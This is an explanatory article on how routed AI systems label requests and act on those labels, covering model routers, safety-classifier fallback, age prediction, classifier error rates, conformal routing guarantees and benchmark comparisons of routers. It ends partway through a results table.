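# Misclassified requests in routed AI systems

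## How routed AI systems label a request and act on the label

Many AI products that look like a single model are routed systems. Software first labels each incoming request with a category, such as easy or hard, safe or risky, adult or minor. The label determines which model answers, which rules apply or which part of a neural network does the computing. A wrong label can cause a misroute, in which the request goes to a model or set of rules other than the one that would have served it best or the one that company policy intended. Routing became widely known in August 2025, when OpenAI put a router in front of GPT-5. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users blamed the router for poor answers.

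Suppose someone photographs two packets of medicine and types "Can I take these together?" into a company's chat assistant. The assistant uses two models, one cheap and one expensive. Before either model runs, a small program called a classifier turns the typed words into a number, the score. In this system, the score estimates how likely the expensive model is to give the better answer. The score is 0.18, which is below the company's threshold of 0.30, so the request is labeled "easy" and the cheap model receives the words and the photograph and writes the answer. The user sees the answer but not the score or the label. The correct label depends on what is in the packets, but the classifier used only the five typed words, not the photograph.

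Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, wrote these steps as a rule. Let P(q) be the estimated probability that the strong model beats the weak one on request q, and let α be a threshold between 0 and 1:

- if P(q) < α, the weak model answers;
- if P(q) ≥ α, the strong model answers.

Raising the threshold α saves money but lowers quality, because more requests go to the weak model. Routing depends only on whether a request's score is above or below α, so if α is above 0.29, requests scoring 0.02 and 0.29 both go to the weak model.

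### Four kinds of routed system

AI systems can sort requests by difficulty or by other properties. Current systems do this with four kinds of component, which differ in what the label controls and who sees it.

A model router chooses which of several models answers a prompt. Microsoft offers one in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and trained it on hundreds of thousands of examples to predict which model in a pool will do best on a given prompt. In the default mode, the router picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is close to the best available. Microsoft gives a gap of 1% to 2% as an example. A cost-saving mode widens the gap to 5% or 6%, and a quality mode ignores price. The response includes the name of the chosen model, so the developer can look it up, but users find out only if the developer tells them.

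A safety classifier is a separate model that checks whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted area. Anthropic runs several of them on every request to its model Claude Fable 5.2. When one flags a request, for example because it involves offensive hacking techniques, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. This is called fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a notice about the switch and a tag on the answer naming the model that wrote it, so the user can see the label at least roughly.

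In a policy selector, the label determines which set of rules applies. ChatGPT has one that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it uses signals such as general conversation topics, when the account is active and how long it has existed, and it can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up. ChatGPT automatically places users it estimates to be under 18 in a version with stronger protections, which OpenAI announced in August 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Users can find their age category in the account settings.

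A gating network sorts tokens (words or pieces of words) inside a single model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the many sub-networks, called experts, and the gating network is the small layer that picks them. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) puts this design in the same broad family as model routers, since both save computation by running only part of what is available. Microsoft's router has one such model in its pool, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 128 experts, so a request can go through a model router and then, token by token, through a gating network. The gating network's label is just the number of an expert. Nobody sees it in ordinary use, and it need not correspond to any subject a person would recognise.

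### Where labels come from and how they go wrong

A classifier can be a simple rule of thumb that needs no training. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, mention rules based on the length of the text or the rarity of its words. A trained classifier needs examples with known outcomes, and where its designers get them matters a good deal.

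Ong and colleagues took their training data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They started with about 80,000 of these comparisons. There were too few between any two models to learn much from, so they grouped the models into ten tiers by their standing on the site, treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak, and kept only the prompt and the winner. They then trained the classifier to give the highest possible probability to the votes people had cast. They also added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700.

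A vote records which answer someone preferred, which is not quite the same as which model the request required. Moslem and Kelleher describe a later system, Meta-Router, whose designers treat such comparisons as plentiful but biased and correct for the bias statistically.

Safety classifiers can start from written rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company wrote rules for what is and isn't restricted in biology, produced training examples from those rules and trained the classifier on them. When the classifier flagged too much, staff rewrote the rules with outside advice, made new examples and retrained it.

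Short text is the most obvious source of error. TrueFoundry, which sells software for passing requests to different models, acknowledges that its free classifier judges a prompt by its shape and not by how hard it really is. Missing context also causes errors. LiteLLM, which makes a comparable product, gives the example of a user who asks for a plan to redesign a component and then writes "Yes, go ahead". The reply looks trivial on its own but authorises a substantial piece of work. LiteLLM has since given one of its classifiers access to earlier messages, but its rule-based scorer still works without them. Ong and colleagues removed every prompt shorter than 16 characters from their training data, so that data would not have helped with "Yes, go ahead", which has 13. Microsoft's router accepts images but routes on the text alone, so it would miss details shown only in a picture, such as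 two packets of medicine.

Extra context can also lead to wrong labels. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause a flag.

A router's training data can differ from the real traffic it handles. Of the conversations that Ong and colleagues used, 81% were in English, so a company whose customers mostly write in another language has some reason to test a router trained on them before trusting it. Training on the company's own logs is difficult for a different reason: they record only the answer from the model that served each request, not what the other model would have written. Moslem and Kelleher cite work by Tsiourvas and colleagues that tries to correct for this gap.

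Some errors come from decisions that people made before the classifier saw any request, such as using one label for very different things or choosing which kind of mistake to prefer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the system blocked almost all biology queries, so a question about a blood test could get the same treatment as a question about engineering a virus. Anthropic did this knowingly, judging that misuse could be catastrophic and that a broad label would let everyone else use the model sooner. The narrower classifier that replaced it in August 2026 still flags some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Similarly, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that when the company is not confident about a user's age, it defaults to the safer experience.

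### Counting the errors

A false positive is a request that the classifier flags although it lies outside the restricted area. A false negative is a request that the classifier passes although it lies inside. Anthropic has published figures for a classifier that looks for questions about nuclear weapons. It used example prompts from the US National Nuclear Security Administration to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions, had no false positives, and got 96.2% of all its labels right. Those figures are enough to work out the rest. Scaled to 1,000 prompts, they come to roughly this:

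| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About nuclear weapons | 693 | 38 (false negatives) | 731 |
| Harmless | 0 (false positives) | 269 | 269 |

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts must have been about weapons, a much higher share than in ordinary traffic, and the zero result comes from a fairly small number of harmless prompts.

A classifier assigns its label to requests that score above a threshold, and moving that threshold to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other. If Anthropic lowered it, the classifier would catch some of the 38 questions it missed. It might also flag some of the 269 harmless ones, such as the nuclear engineering coursework that Anthropic gives as an example of what an overcautious system would refuse. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Only a classifier whose scores perfectly separate harmful questions from harmless ones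 can avoid this tradeoff.

A model router has no restricted area, so its errors are described by their effect on cost and answer quality. Sending an easy request to an expensive model wastes money, while sending a hard request to a cheap model produces a worse answer. These errors don't simply cancel out, because the operator keeps the savings from the second kind while the user gets the worse answer.

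### When the label is not the problem

A classifier can label a request correctly and still leave the user with a bad outcome. If a vaccine researcher asks Fable 5.2 about growing a virus, for example, the request will probably fall back to a weaker model. The label is correct under Anthropic's policy, which deliberately restricts dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve either medicine or a weapon. A more accurate classifier would still flag the request, so the problem is the action attached to the label. Anthropic's proposed remedy is trusted access, which gives legitimate researchers a separate route to the capabilities the company withholds from the general public.

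The routing software can also break, which may send a correctly labeled request to the wrong model. Goldman reported that, after the complaints about GPT-5, OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing.

Microsoft's router redirects a request to the next most suitable model when the chosen one has a temporary problem, so a developer can't tell from the model's name in the response alone whether the prompt or an outage determined the choice. Anthropic's developer interface separates the two cases. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the fallback, while an overload or server error on the requested model is returned to the developer as an error. Anyone counting misroutes needs a record of this distinction, or the count will include requests that were redirected because of outages.

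### Choosing before or after an answer exists

In the medicine example, the system labeled the request before answering it. Moslem and Kelleher call this routing: the system makes one choice, based on the request. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, another component scores the answer, and a poor score sends the request to a more capable model. The scorer would have the cheap model's reply, which might name both drugs, so it would have much more to work with than the five words the user typed. However, a hard request uses both models, and the user waits for both.

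*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out that a router that chooses once can pick from a large pool of models but cannot change its choice after the answer arrives. A conventional cascade can reconsider the answer but cannot freely choose which model comes next. Products often combine the two designs. Anthropic's classifiers can stop Fable before or during an answer, and the request then moves to a less capable model, whereas a cascade usually moves requests to a more capable one.

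Both designs spread because they save money. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that the fees for commercial models could differ by a factor of a hundred, and they built a cascade that matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. On the HEADLINES benchmark, the cascade matched GPT-4 at one fifth of the cost, which *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) cites as a more concrete case. In 2024, Ong and colleagues objected that calling several models for one request can slow the answer down. Their router chose one model per request and cut costs by more than half on public benchmarks, with little loss of quality.

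Routing is now an ordinary commercial feature. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) introduced another model router in September. The router's classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026) reports that, in Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and had a success rate ten points lower.

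### How long a label lasts

A gating network makes a separate choice for each token at each layer. Microsoft's router chooses again for every prompt, so a bad choice doesn't necessarily affect later prompts.

Other labels persist, an arrangement known as sticky routing. For developers who use Anthropic's automatic fallback, the system records which model took over a conversation and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it for about an hour. This avoids paying for another attempt that the classifier would predictably refuse, but a single false positive can determine which model answers the next twenty questions, whatever they are about. In the Claude apps, the switch lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes the model back. Even then, the same safeguards may trigger again because the message that triggered them is still part of the conversation.

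ChatGPT's age label belongs to the account and persists across conversations. It can change in either direction as new signals come in, so an adult who has long used the ordinary version may be moved to the teenage one. OpenAI then emails the user and prompts them to verify their age. An adult can get the label removed with a live selfie or an identity document, depending on the country, and OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account.

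## What probability theory says about the cost of a wrong label

The harm from a classifier's errors depends not only on its error rate but also on how much the models or rules behind the labels differ, how rarely the thing it looks for occurs, and how long a label stays in force. Simple probability can give rough estimates for each of these.

### Misrouting between two models

Take an imaginary company with two models and a model router. Of its requests, 30% are hard. The strong model gets 95% of easy requests and 80% of hard ones right, while the weak model gets 94% and 40%. A perfect router would send every easy request to the weak model and every hard one to the strong model, for an accuracy of

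0.70 × 94% + 0.30 × 80% = 89.8%.

If the router mislabels 10% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones, accuracy falls to

0.70 × (0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 95%) + 0.30 × (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%) ≈ 88.7%.

That loss is small for a router that is wrong one time in ten. Out of 10,000 requests, 700 easy ones go to the strong model, which answers about 7 more of them correctly than the weak model would have. Another 300 hard ones go to the weak model, which answers 120 fewer correctly than the strong model would have, so the hard requests account for the entire loss. The misrouted easy requests mainly increase the cost, because the strong model now handles 34% of the traffic instead of 30%.

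A router's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the answers. If a router mislabels 1,000 of the 10,000 requests, the company gets 89.9% of its answers right when all the mislabeled requests are easy, but 85.8% when they are all hard.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. It assigns a penalty c to each call to the strong model, measured in the same units as a wrong answer. The loss from misrouting a request is then the difference between the two models' chances of being right, adjusted for c. If c is 0.05, the loss is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 for a hard request sent to the weak model and 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 for an easy request sent to the strong model. If c is below 0.01, the company should use the strong model for every request, which would give 90.5% accuracy.

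The calculation assumes that misrouted requests are typical of their type. A real router may make most of its mistakes on borderline requests, where the two models differ less, which would make the loss smaller. The loss would be larger if the router tended to miss the hard requests that the weak model handles worst.

### Rare requests and false flags

Safety classifiers usually look for something rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are truly restricted, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 950 restricted requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are right. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer directly:

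P(restricted | flag) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087.

People tend to expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare restricted requests are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to software that detects computer break-ins and concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well such software performs. The same is true here, since catching every restricted request would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to nearly half.

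Overall accuracy hides the problem. This classifier labels 99.0% of requests correctly, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

A test set with many restricted requests, like the one for Anthropic's nuclear classifier, also hides this problem. On that mix, more than 99% of the hypothetical classifier's flags would be correct. It would also have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 269 harmless prompts, so finding no false flags in a sample of that size can't rule out a false flag rate of 1%.

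The 9% figure assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same in live traffic as in testing. It also assumes that the operator knows how common restricted requests are, which is hard to measure because the classifier misses some of them.

### Reviewing only the flagged requests

An operator can reduce false flags by adding a review stage, a slower and more thorough classifier that runs only on requests the initial screen flagged. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

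| | Restricted | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the screen | 950 | 9,990 |
| Still flagged after review | 855 | about 500 |
| Passed in the end | 145 | about 998,500 |

About 63% of the remaining flags are correct, up from 9%. But misses have risen from 50 to 145, because the review stage cleared 95 restricted requests that the screen had caught. Even a perfect review stage would remove only the false flags and leave the original 50 misses, because those requests never reach it.

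The operator has to send more requests to review to catch some of those misses. Suppose a lower threshold lets the screen catch 99% of restricted requests but also makes it flag 5% of harmless ones. If the review stage performs as before, total misses fall from 145 to 109. The review stage then has to check about 51,000 requests instead of 11,000, and about 2,500 harmless requests are still flagged after review.

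Medical laboratories retest positive samples for the same reason. *One or two serological assay testing strategy for diagnosis*, a modelling study of blood tests for hepatitis B and C, found that retesting could cut false positives from 1,000 to 10 in an example where the first test wrongly flagged 10% of healthy people and the follow-up test 1%. Since 10 is exactly 1% of 1,000, the model evidently treats the two tests' errors as unrelated.

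Two classifiers may not be independent, especially if they learned from the same examples. Running an identical classifier again would repeat its answers and remove no false flags. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends using a different test when independent repeats of the same one are hard to get. For an operator, this means measuring the review stage on requests that the screen has already flagged, because a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary harmless requests could wrongly flag a much larger share of the harmless requests that look most suspicious.

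### Many routed steps in a row

An AI agent may take 20 steps to finish a task, with a routing decision at each step. If every decision is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About one run in three therefore contains at least one misroute. A misroute doesn't always produce a wrong result, since the weak model in the first example still got 40% of hard requests right.

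Correlation between errors changes the share of error-free runs but not the average number of errors, which stays at 0.4 per run. Suppose that 90% of tasks are straightforward, with 99.5% of labels correct, and the other 10% are awkward, with 84.5% correct. Average accuracy is still 98%, but about 82% of runs are now error-free. The errors are concentrated in the awkward tasks, only about 3% of which finish without one. If all the errors fell in the same runs, 98% of runs would be error-free and the other 2% would be wrong at every step. If no two errors fell in the same run, only 60% would be error-free.

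An early mistake can also cause later ones, for example when a weak model writes a bad plan that makes later steps look easier than they are. If the 98% applies to steps where all earlier steps were correct, this doesn't change the 67%, but it does affect how badly the remaining third of runs go.

Correlated failures also make a backup model less useful. If two models each fail on 20% of requests and their failures are independent, both fail on 4%. If they fail on the same requests, both fail on 20% and the backup doesn't help. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) points out that models with similar training data or architecture tend to fail together, so a weaker model that fails on different requests can be the better backup.

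### Labels that last

Sticky routing, in which a flag lasts until the end of the conversation, turns a small error rate into a larger one. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently, in conversations of 20 messages. If each flag affects only the message that caused it, 1% of messages are affected. With sticky routing, message k is unaffected only if none of the first k messages caused a flag, which has probability 0.99ᵏ. The share of affected messages grows from 1% at the first message to 9.6% at the tenth and 18.2% at the twentieth, and averages 9.9%.

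In conversations of 100 messages, the average share would be about 37%. If the label expired after five messages, the share would stay below 5% however long the conversation lasted. An expiry rule, like the one-hour limit in Anthropic's automatic fallback, can therefore prevent much of the harm without improving the classifier.

The assumption of independence is doubtful here, because a classifier that rereads the whole conversation will probably react to the same passage each time. In the extreme case, 1% of conversations would trigger a flag on every message and the rest would never trigger one. Sticky routing would then make no difference, because every message in those conversations would be routed away from the original model anyway.

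### When to pass a decision on

In all five calculations, the classifier labels every case, but it could pass uncertain ones to a more capable model or a person. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when it should. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and passing the case on has a loss of c. If the most likely label has probability p, choosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should label the case only when 1 − p is smaller than c.

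*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the version for two labels. If p is now the probability that a request is restricted, the classifier should

- label it restricted if p > 1 − c;
- label it harmless if p < c;
- pass it on otherwise.

With c at 0.2, the classifier decides when p is above 0.8 or below 0.2. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so a classifier can follow Chow's rule without estimating every probability precisely.

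This version treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If missing a restricted request is ten times as bad as a false flag, the same reasoning lets the classifier label a request harmless only when p is below 0.02. The rule also relies on correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff when the estimates contain errors, and that using a separate threshold for each class worked better on satellite-type sensor images.

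Chow's rule is also limited for routing because it uses the same cost c for every case, as if whoever took over were equally reliable on all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result learning to defer. In one of their examples, a skin-cancer model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, but the doctor who would take over is even worse, so the model should decide for itself despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues proved that their method reduces to ordinary rejection when the next decision-maker has the same expected loss on every case.

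Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when only wrong answers count, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. To train such a system, they treated "defer" as one more label and replaced the count of errors, which is hard to minimise directly, with a smoother measure. They proved that this measure is consistent, meaning that a sufficiently flexible system that minimised it would make the same decisions as the ideal rule.

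Mozannar and Sontag trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that a classifier of limited capacity could concentrate on cases the expert handles badly. A company that buys finished models can't do this. It can instead leave the models unchanged and train only the router, which *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) calls a two-stage method. Most model routers work this way. Researchers have since proved consistency for systems with several experts, and *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) extends such results to any number of classifiers, whether the system picks one at the start or tries them in a cascade. However, consistency describes the ideal outcome of training and doesn't limit how often a particular router will be wrong.

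### When confidence is a poor guide

Many cascades use a simpler rule, based only on how confident the cheap model is in its answer. Jitkrittum and colleagues compared this with the best possible rule, which is to call the expensive model only when

P(expensive model is right) − P(cheap model is right) > c.

The cheap model's confidence covers only its own chance of being right, not the expensive model's. Suppose the cheap model has a 50% chance of being right on request A and 60% on request B, while the expensive model has a 55% chance on A and 95% on B. A rule based on the cheap model's confidence would send A to the expensive model before B, although the switch would raise the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points on A and 35 on B.

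Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that confidence works as well as the ideal rule when both rank requests in the same order. This happens, for instance, when the expensive model is equally reliable on every request. They found that confidence can fail when the expensive model is a specialist, when some requests have unreliable reference answers, or when the traffic differs from the training data.

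The experiments tested each situation with image classifiers. In the specialist test, a small general model could pass images to a larger one trained on every dog picture in the training set but only a small fraction of the other pictures. The confidence rule sent the specialist many images that weren't dogs, which it classified poorly. In the noise test, some classes of training image were given random labels, and the confidence rule wasted calls on images that neither model could classify. In the third test, both models were trained on data in which some classes were rare, then tested on a balanced set. The larger model handled the rare classes better, but the smaller model's confidence didn't reflect this.

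A small additional network helped in all three. It used the first model's output to predict whether the second model, which takes more compute, would do better, so the system didn't have to run the second model to find out. But when the specialist's training data included 8% of the non-dog images, the specialist's advantage became harder to predict, and the added network could fit its own training data closely yet fail on new images. These experiments didn't include language models, but the inequality applies to any pair of models.

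### Routing with a statistical guarantee

The rules so far need good estimates of probabilities that nobody knows exactly. Conformal methods instead work with whatever scores a router produces. They use a calibration set, which is a set of requests with known outcomes, to find a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen level.

Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, applied this to model routers. Their system may call several models for one request and combine the answers, and it counts a failure when none of the chosen models would have answered correctly. Raising the threshold λ adds models to the set and never removes any. RACER picks the lowest λ for which

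(failures in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration requests and α is the failure rate the operator will accept. The added 1 treats the next request as a failure in advance. With 999 calibration requests and α at 10%, the threshold may allow up to 99 failures. With fewer than nine requests, no threshold can qualify.

Hao and colleagues proved that the average failure rate on new requests then stays at or below α, however poor the router's scores are, though a bad router has to call more models. Their theorem requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new request could have been any of the calibration requests. A change in what users ask can break this condition, and so can an attacker who chooses the requests.

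Including a model that can answer correctly doesn't guarantee that the system will give the right answer, because the other models may outvote it. RACER also counts abstaining as a success when no model can answer. In tests with seven open models on four benchmarks, RACER raised the average accuracy of the best base router from 60.9% to as much as 62.1%. On one of the four, a Chinese-language benchmark, it slightly lowered that router's accuracy, from 51.0% to 50.7%.

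Kasa and colleagues' method, CopRoute, improves on RACER by accounting for failures that models share. RACER scores each model separately, so it may call several that fail on the same requests. CopRoute orders the models by how many requests each one answers that the earlier ones missed. For the same guaranteed limit on failures, it needed a median of 24% fewer model calls than a version of RACER, and up to 79% fewer.

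Conformal guarantees are harder to justify for agents because each step depends on earlier ones. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a router that decides at each step whether a small model should hand over to a larger one. The router uses ordinary calibration, which makes predicted probabilities match observed frequencies on average. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't limit the misrouting rate in any particular deployment, and that the system doesn't check whether steps are exchangeable.

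Without such a guarantee, a router can pass a test and still fail on new requests. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, simulated a company that audits many routers and deploys the cheapest one that meets its limits on errors and on unanswered requests. On new requests, 32% of the deployed routers broke one of those limits, by about 3 percentage points on average. Choosing the cheapest of many candidates favours those that only just passed, and some of those passed by luck. Requiring candidates to beat each limit by 5 percentage points reduced the failure rate to about 7%. A method that also estimated the uncertainty in each audit result reduced it to 0.7%, although it approved a router slightly less often and the approved routers cost more to run.

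### What an average guarantee leaves open

RACER's guarantee is an average over all requests. An operator may care more about the requests that went to the cheap model, and their failure rate can be much higher. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give a simple example. One stage of a cascade accepts 10 of 100 requests and answers 2 of those 10 wrongly. That is 2% of all requests but 20% of the requests the stage handled. In general,

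failure rate among routed requests = share of all requests that are routed and fail / share of all requests that are routed.

If a company promises that at most 5% of all requests will go to the cheap model and fail, and only 10% of requests go there, half of those could fail without breaking the promise.

Counting over all requests does have an advantage in a cascade. Only one stage's answer reaches the user, so the stages' contributions to the error rate add up. Sun and colleagues use this to give each stage its own error budget and find which stage exceeds it. All three stages of their test cascade passed on three benchmarks, but the total budget was 45%, so nearly half of all requests could end in a wrong answer that some stage had accepted.

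*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026), a paper from a student workshop at the ACL computational linguistics conference, instead limits the failure rate among requests routed to the cheap model. It counts a failure only when the cheap model is wrong and the expensive one would have been right. The method chooses a threshold so that, with at least 90% probability, this failure rate is below the chosen tolerance.

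On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Uddin and Bauer allowed up to 30% of the requests sent to the cheap model to fail. Their router sent 37% of requests to that model, and 28.0% of those failed. A threshold tuned in the usual way sent 60%, and 31.7% of those failed, which was over the limit. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the limit was 20%. Their router sent 90% of requests to the cheap model, and 19.1% of those failed. The usual tuning also stayed within the limit on MMLU.

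These tolerances were generous. Sending every request to the cheap model would have produced failure rates of about 35% on GSM8K and 22% on MMLU, so the router had little to improve on. The results also come from a single split of the data. The proof requires the failure rate to fall steadily as the threshold rises, which it did in more than 99% of the steps, but not all.

Base rates limit this method too. Uddin and Bauer show how much better than chance a router must be at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, given how often the cheap model suffices. For one weak model on MMLU, the router would have to select about 11 times as large a share of the safe requests as of the unsafe ones. They consider a ratio above 2 usually out of reach for the simple kind of router they tested.

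Even a limit on the failure rate of routed requests applies only to their average. Suppose 90% of routed requests have a failure rate of 2% and the other 10%, perhaps those in a less common language, have a failure rate of 32%. The average is 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) discusses this gap between average and individual guarantees for statistical prediction in general. Exact guarantees for each individual case are impossible without assumptions about the data.

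In *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing*, Zeng and Jing (2025) worked out what a router would have to do to offer a guarantee for each request. For almost every request on which the cheap model falls short, the router could choose that model with probability at most α. It would therefore have to recognise nearly all such requests individually, which is the problem routing was meant to solve.

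Zeng and Jing proved that separate guarantees are possible for groups of requests, such as those in one language or on one subject. The operator has to define the groups before calibration, and each group must be common enough to supply the calibration data it needs. A rare kind of request, or one that nobody defined as a group, has only the average guarantee.

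## Benchmark tests of how well model routers choose

To find out how often a model router chooses badly, researchers need to know what the other models would have answered. They usually give every question in a test set to every model, grade all the answers and record what each one cost. They can then look up the result of any choice a router makes, so they can test a new router without generating new answers. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) presented an early collection of this kind, with more than 405,000 stored results. A later one, RouterEval, has over 200 million records from more than 8,500 models, according to Moslem and Kelleher.

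### A worked example

Suppose a test has three questions and two models. The cheap model costs 1 cent per question and the strong model costs 10 cents.

| Question | Cheap model | Strong model | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | cheap |
| B | wrong | right | strong |
| C | wrong | wrong | cheap |

The best choice is the cheapest model that gives a right answer. Neither model can answer C, so the best choice there is the cheap one, which wastes less money. Researchers call these choices the oracle, because nobody could make them without seeing the graded answers first. The oracle gets two answers right for 12 cents, while using only the strong model also gets two right but costs 30 cents.

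A router that sends A and B to the cheap model and C, the hardest question, to the strong one also spends 12 cents but gets only one answer right (33%). Picking the strong model at random one time in three would cost 12 cents on average and get 44% of answers right, so a router can judge difficulty perfectly and still do worse than chance.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, define the gap to the oracle as

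1 − (router's accuracy / oracle's accuracy),

which is 50% here, and average it over many datasets. They also compare each router with random choice and with the best single model. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, count how often a router gets a right answer from the cheapest model that could have given one, which is once in three here. They also divide the router's cost by the oracle's. That ratio is a perfect-looking 1 in this example, although the router spent the money on the wrong question.

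### Comparisons with simple baselines

Li and colleagues tested ten routing methods on about 400,000 answers from 33 models. In the part of the test that used 13 large models, GPT-5 was the best single model. The best routers beat its average accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others never reached that accuracy. FrugalGPT, the cascade whose designers had reported savings of up to 98%, was among those that had trouble cutting costs without losing accuracy. The commercial router from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, though it chose from its own list of models, not the 13 in the test.

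Lu and colleagues ran 12 routers on 8,400 questions in 44 subject categories. None reached the oracle's accuracy, mainly because they paid for large models when smaller ones would have been enough. MIRT-BERT achieved about 77% of the accuracy possible with its models, at nearly five times the ideal cost. vLLM's Semantic Router and CARROT did better, each costing about 35% less than always using its own best model and losing less than 2% in accuracy. Microsoft's router came first in the overall ranking, and the commercial router Not Diamond came last. The ranking compared routers only with one another, not with random choice.

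*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) used 800 questions to compare six commercial routers, in 14 settings, with a random baseline. The baseline chose at random between Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in the proportion that made its average cost equal to the router's. None of the 14 settings beat the baseline. The table gives each router's best setting.

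| Router | Accuracy compared with random choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | −1.0 |
| Nadir | −1.4 |
| OpenRouter | −2.0 |
| Microsoft | −2.2 |
| Not Diamond | −4.1 |
| Orca | −10.5 |

Only vLLM's shortfall is within the margin of error, and Wang and colleagues had fitted that router to their own training questions. Microsoft's router did worse in its balanced setting, 8.4 points below random choice. Some of the routers didn't offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the models each router offered, and again no router came out ahead.

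Much of this shortfall probably comes from the list of available models rather than from wrong labels. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so even careful choices between the two could gain very little. But a router that spreads requests over less efficient models can lose a lot. Wang and colleagues also built a router that chose between the same two models by predicted difficulty, and it too did no better than random choice.

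Some vendors now use a similar control. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compared two of the company's routers with a shuffled control that cost the same, using three Gemini models. Both routers cut costs by about 58%. The one that sorts requests by meaning got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right and did significantly better than the control. The rule-based router got 71 right and did not do significantly better than the control.

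Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026) reports that companies credit routing with savings of up to 30%. Savings alone don't show that a router chose well, since choosing at random between an expensive model and a cheap one also saves money.

### What routers respond to

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, asked whether routers respond to a request's difficulty or only to its topic. They presented the work at the EACL computational linguistics conference in March 2026. Their benchmark, DSC (diverse, simple and categorized), has about 3,000 requests. Many are deliberately simple, meaning the weak model answers them as well as the strong one does. These include 540 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, 1,000 short arithmetic word problems, 50 sums with a single operation, 50 beginner programming tasks and 200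 factual questions. The benchmark also covers translation, everyday chatbot requests, messages containing personal information and requests for harmful content.

The researchers tested three open-source routers from the RouteLLM project, each built on a different prediction technique, with GPT-4o as the strong model. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon, one for Meta's Llama models and one for Anthropic's Claude models. The table shows the percentage of requests each router sent to its strong model.

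| Requests | Matrix factorization | BERT | Causal LLM | Random choice | Amazon (Llama) | Amazon (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner programming | 100 | 100 | 92 | 57 | 32 | 30 |
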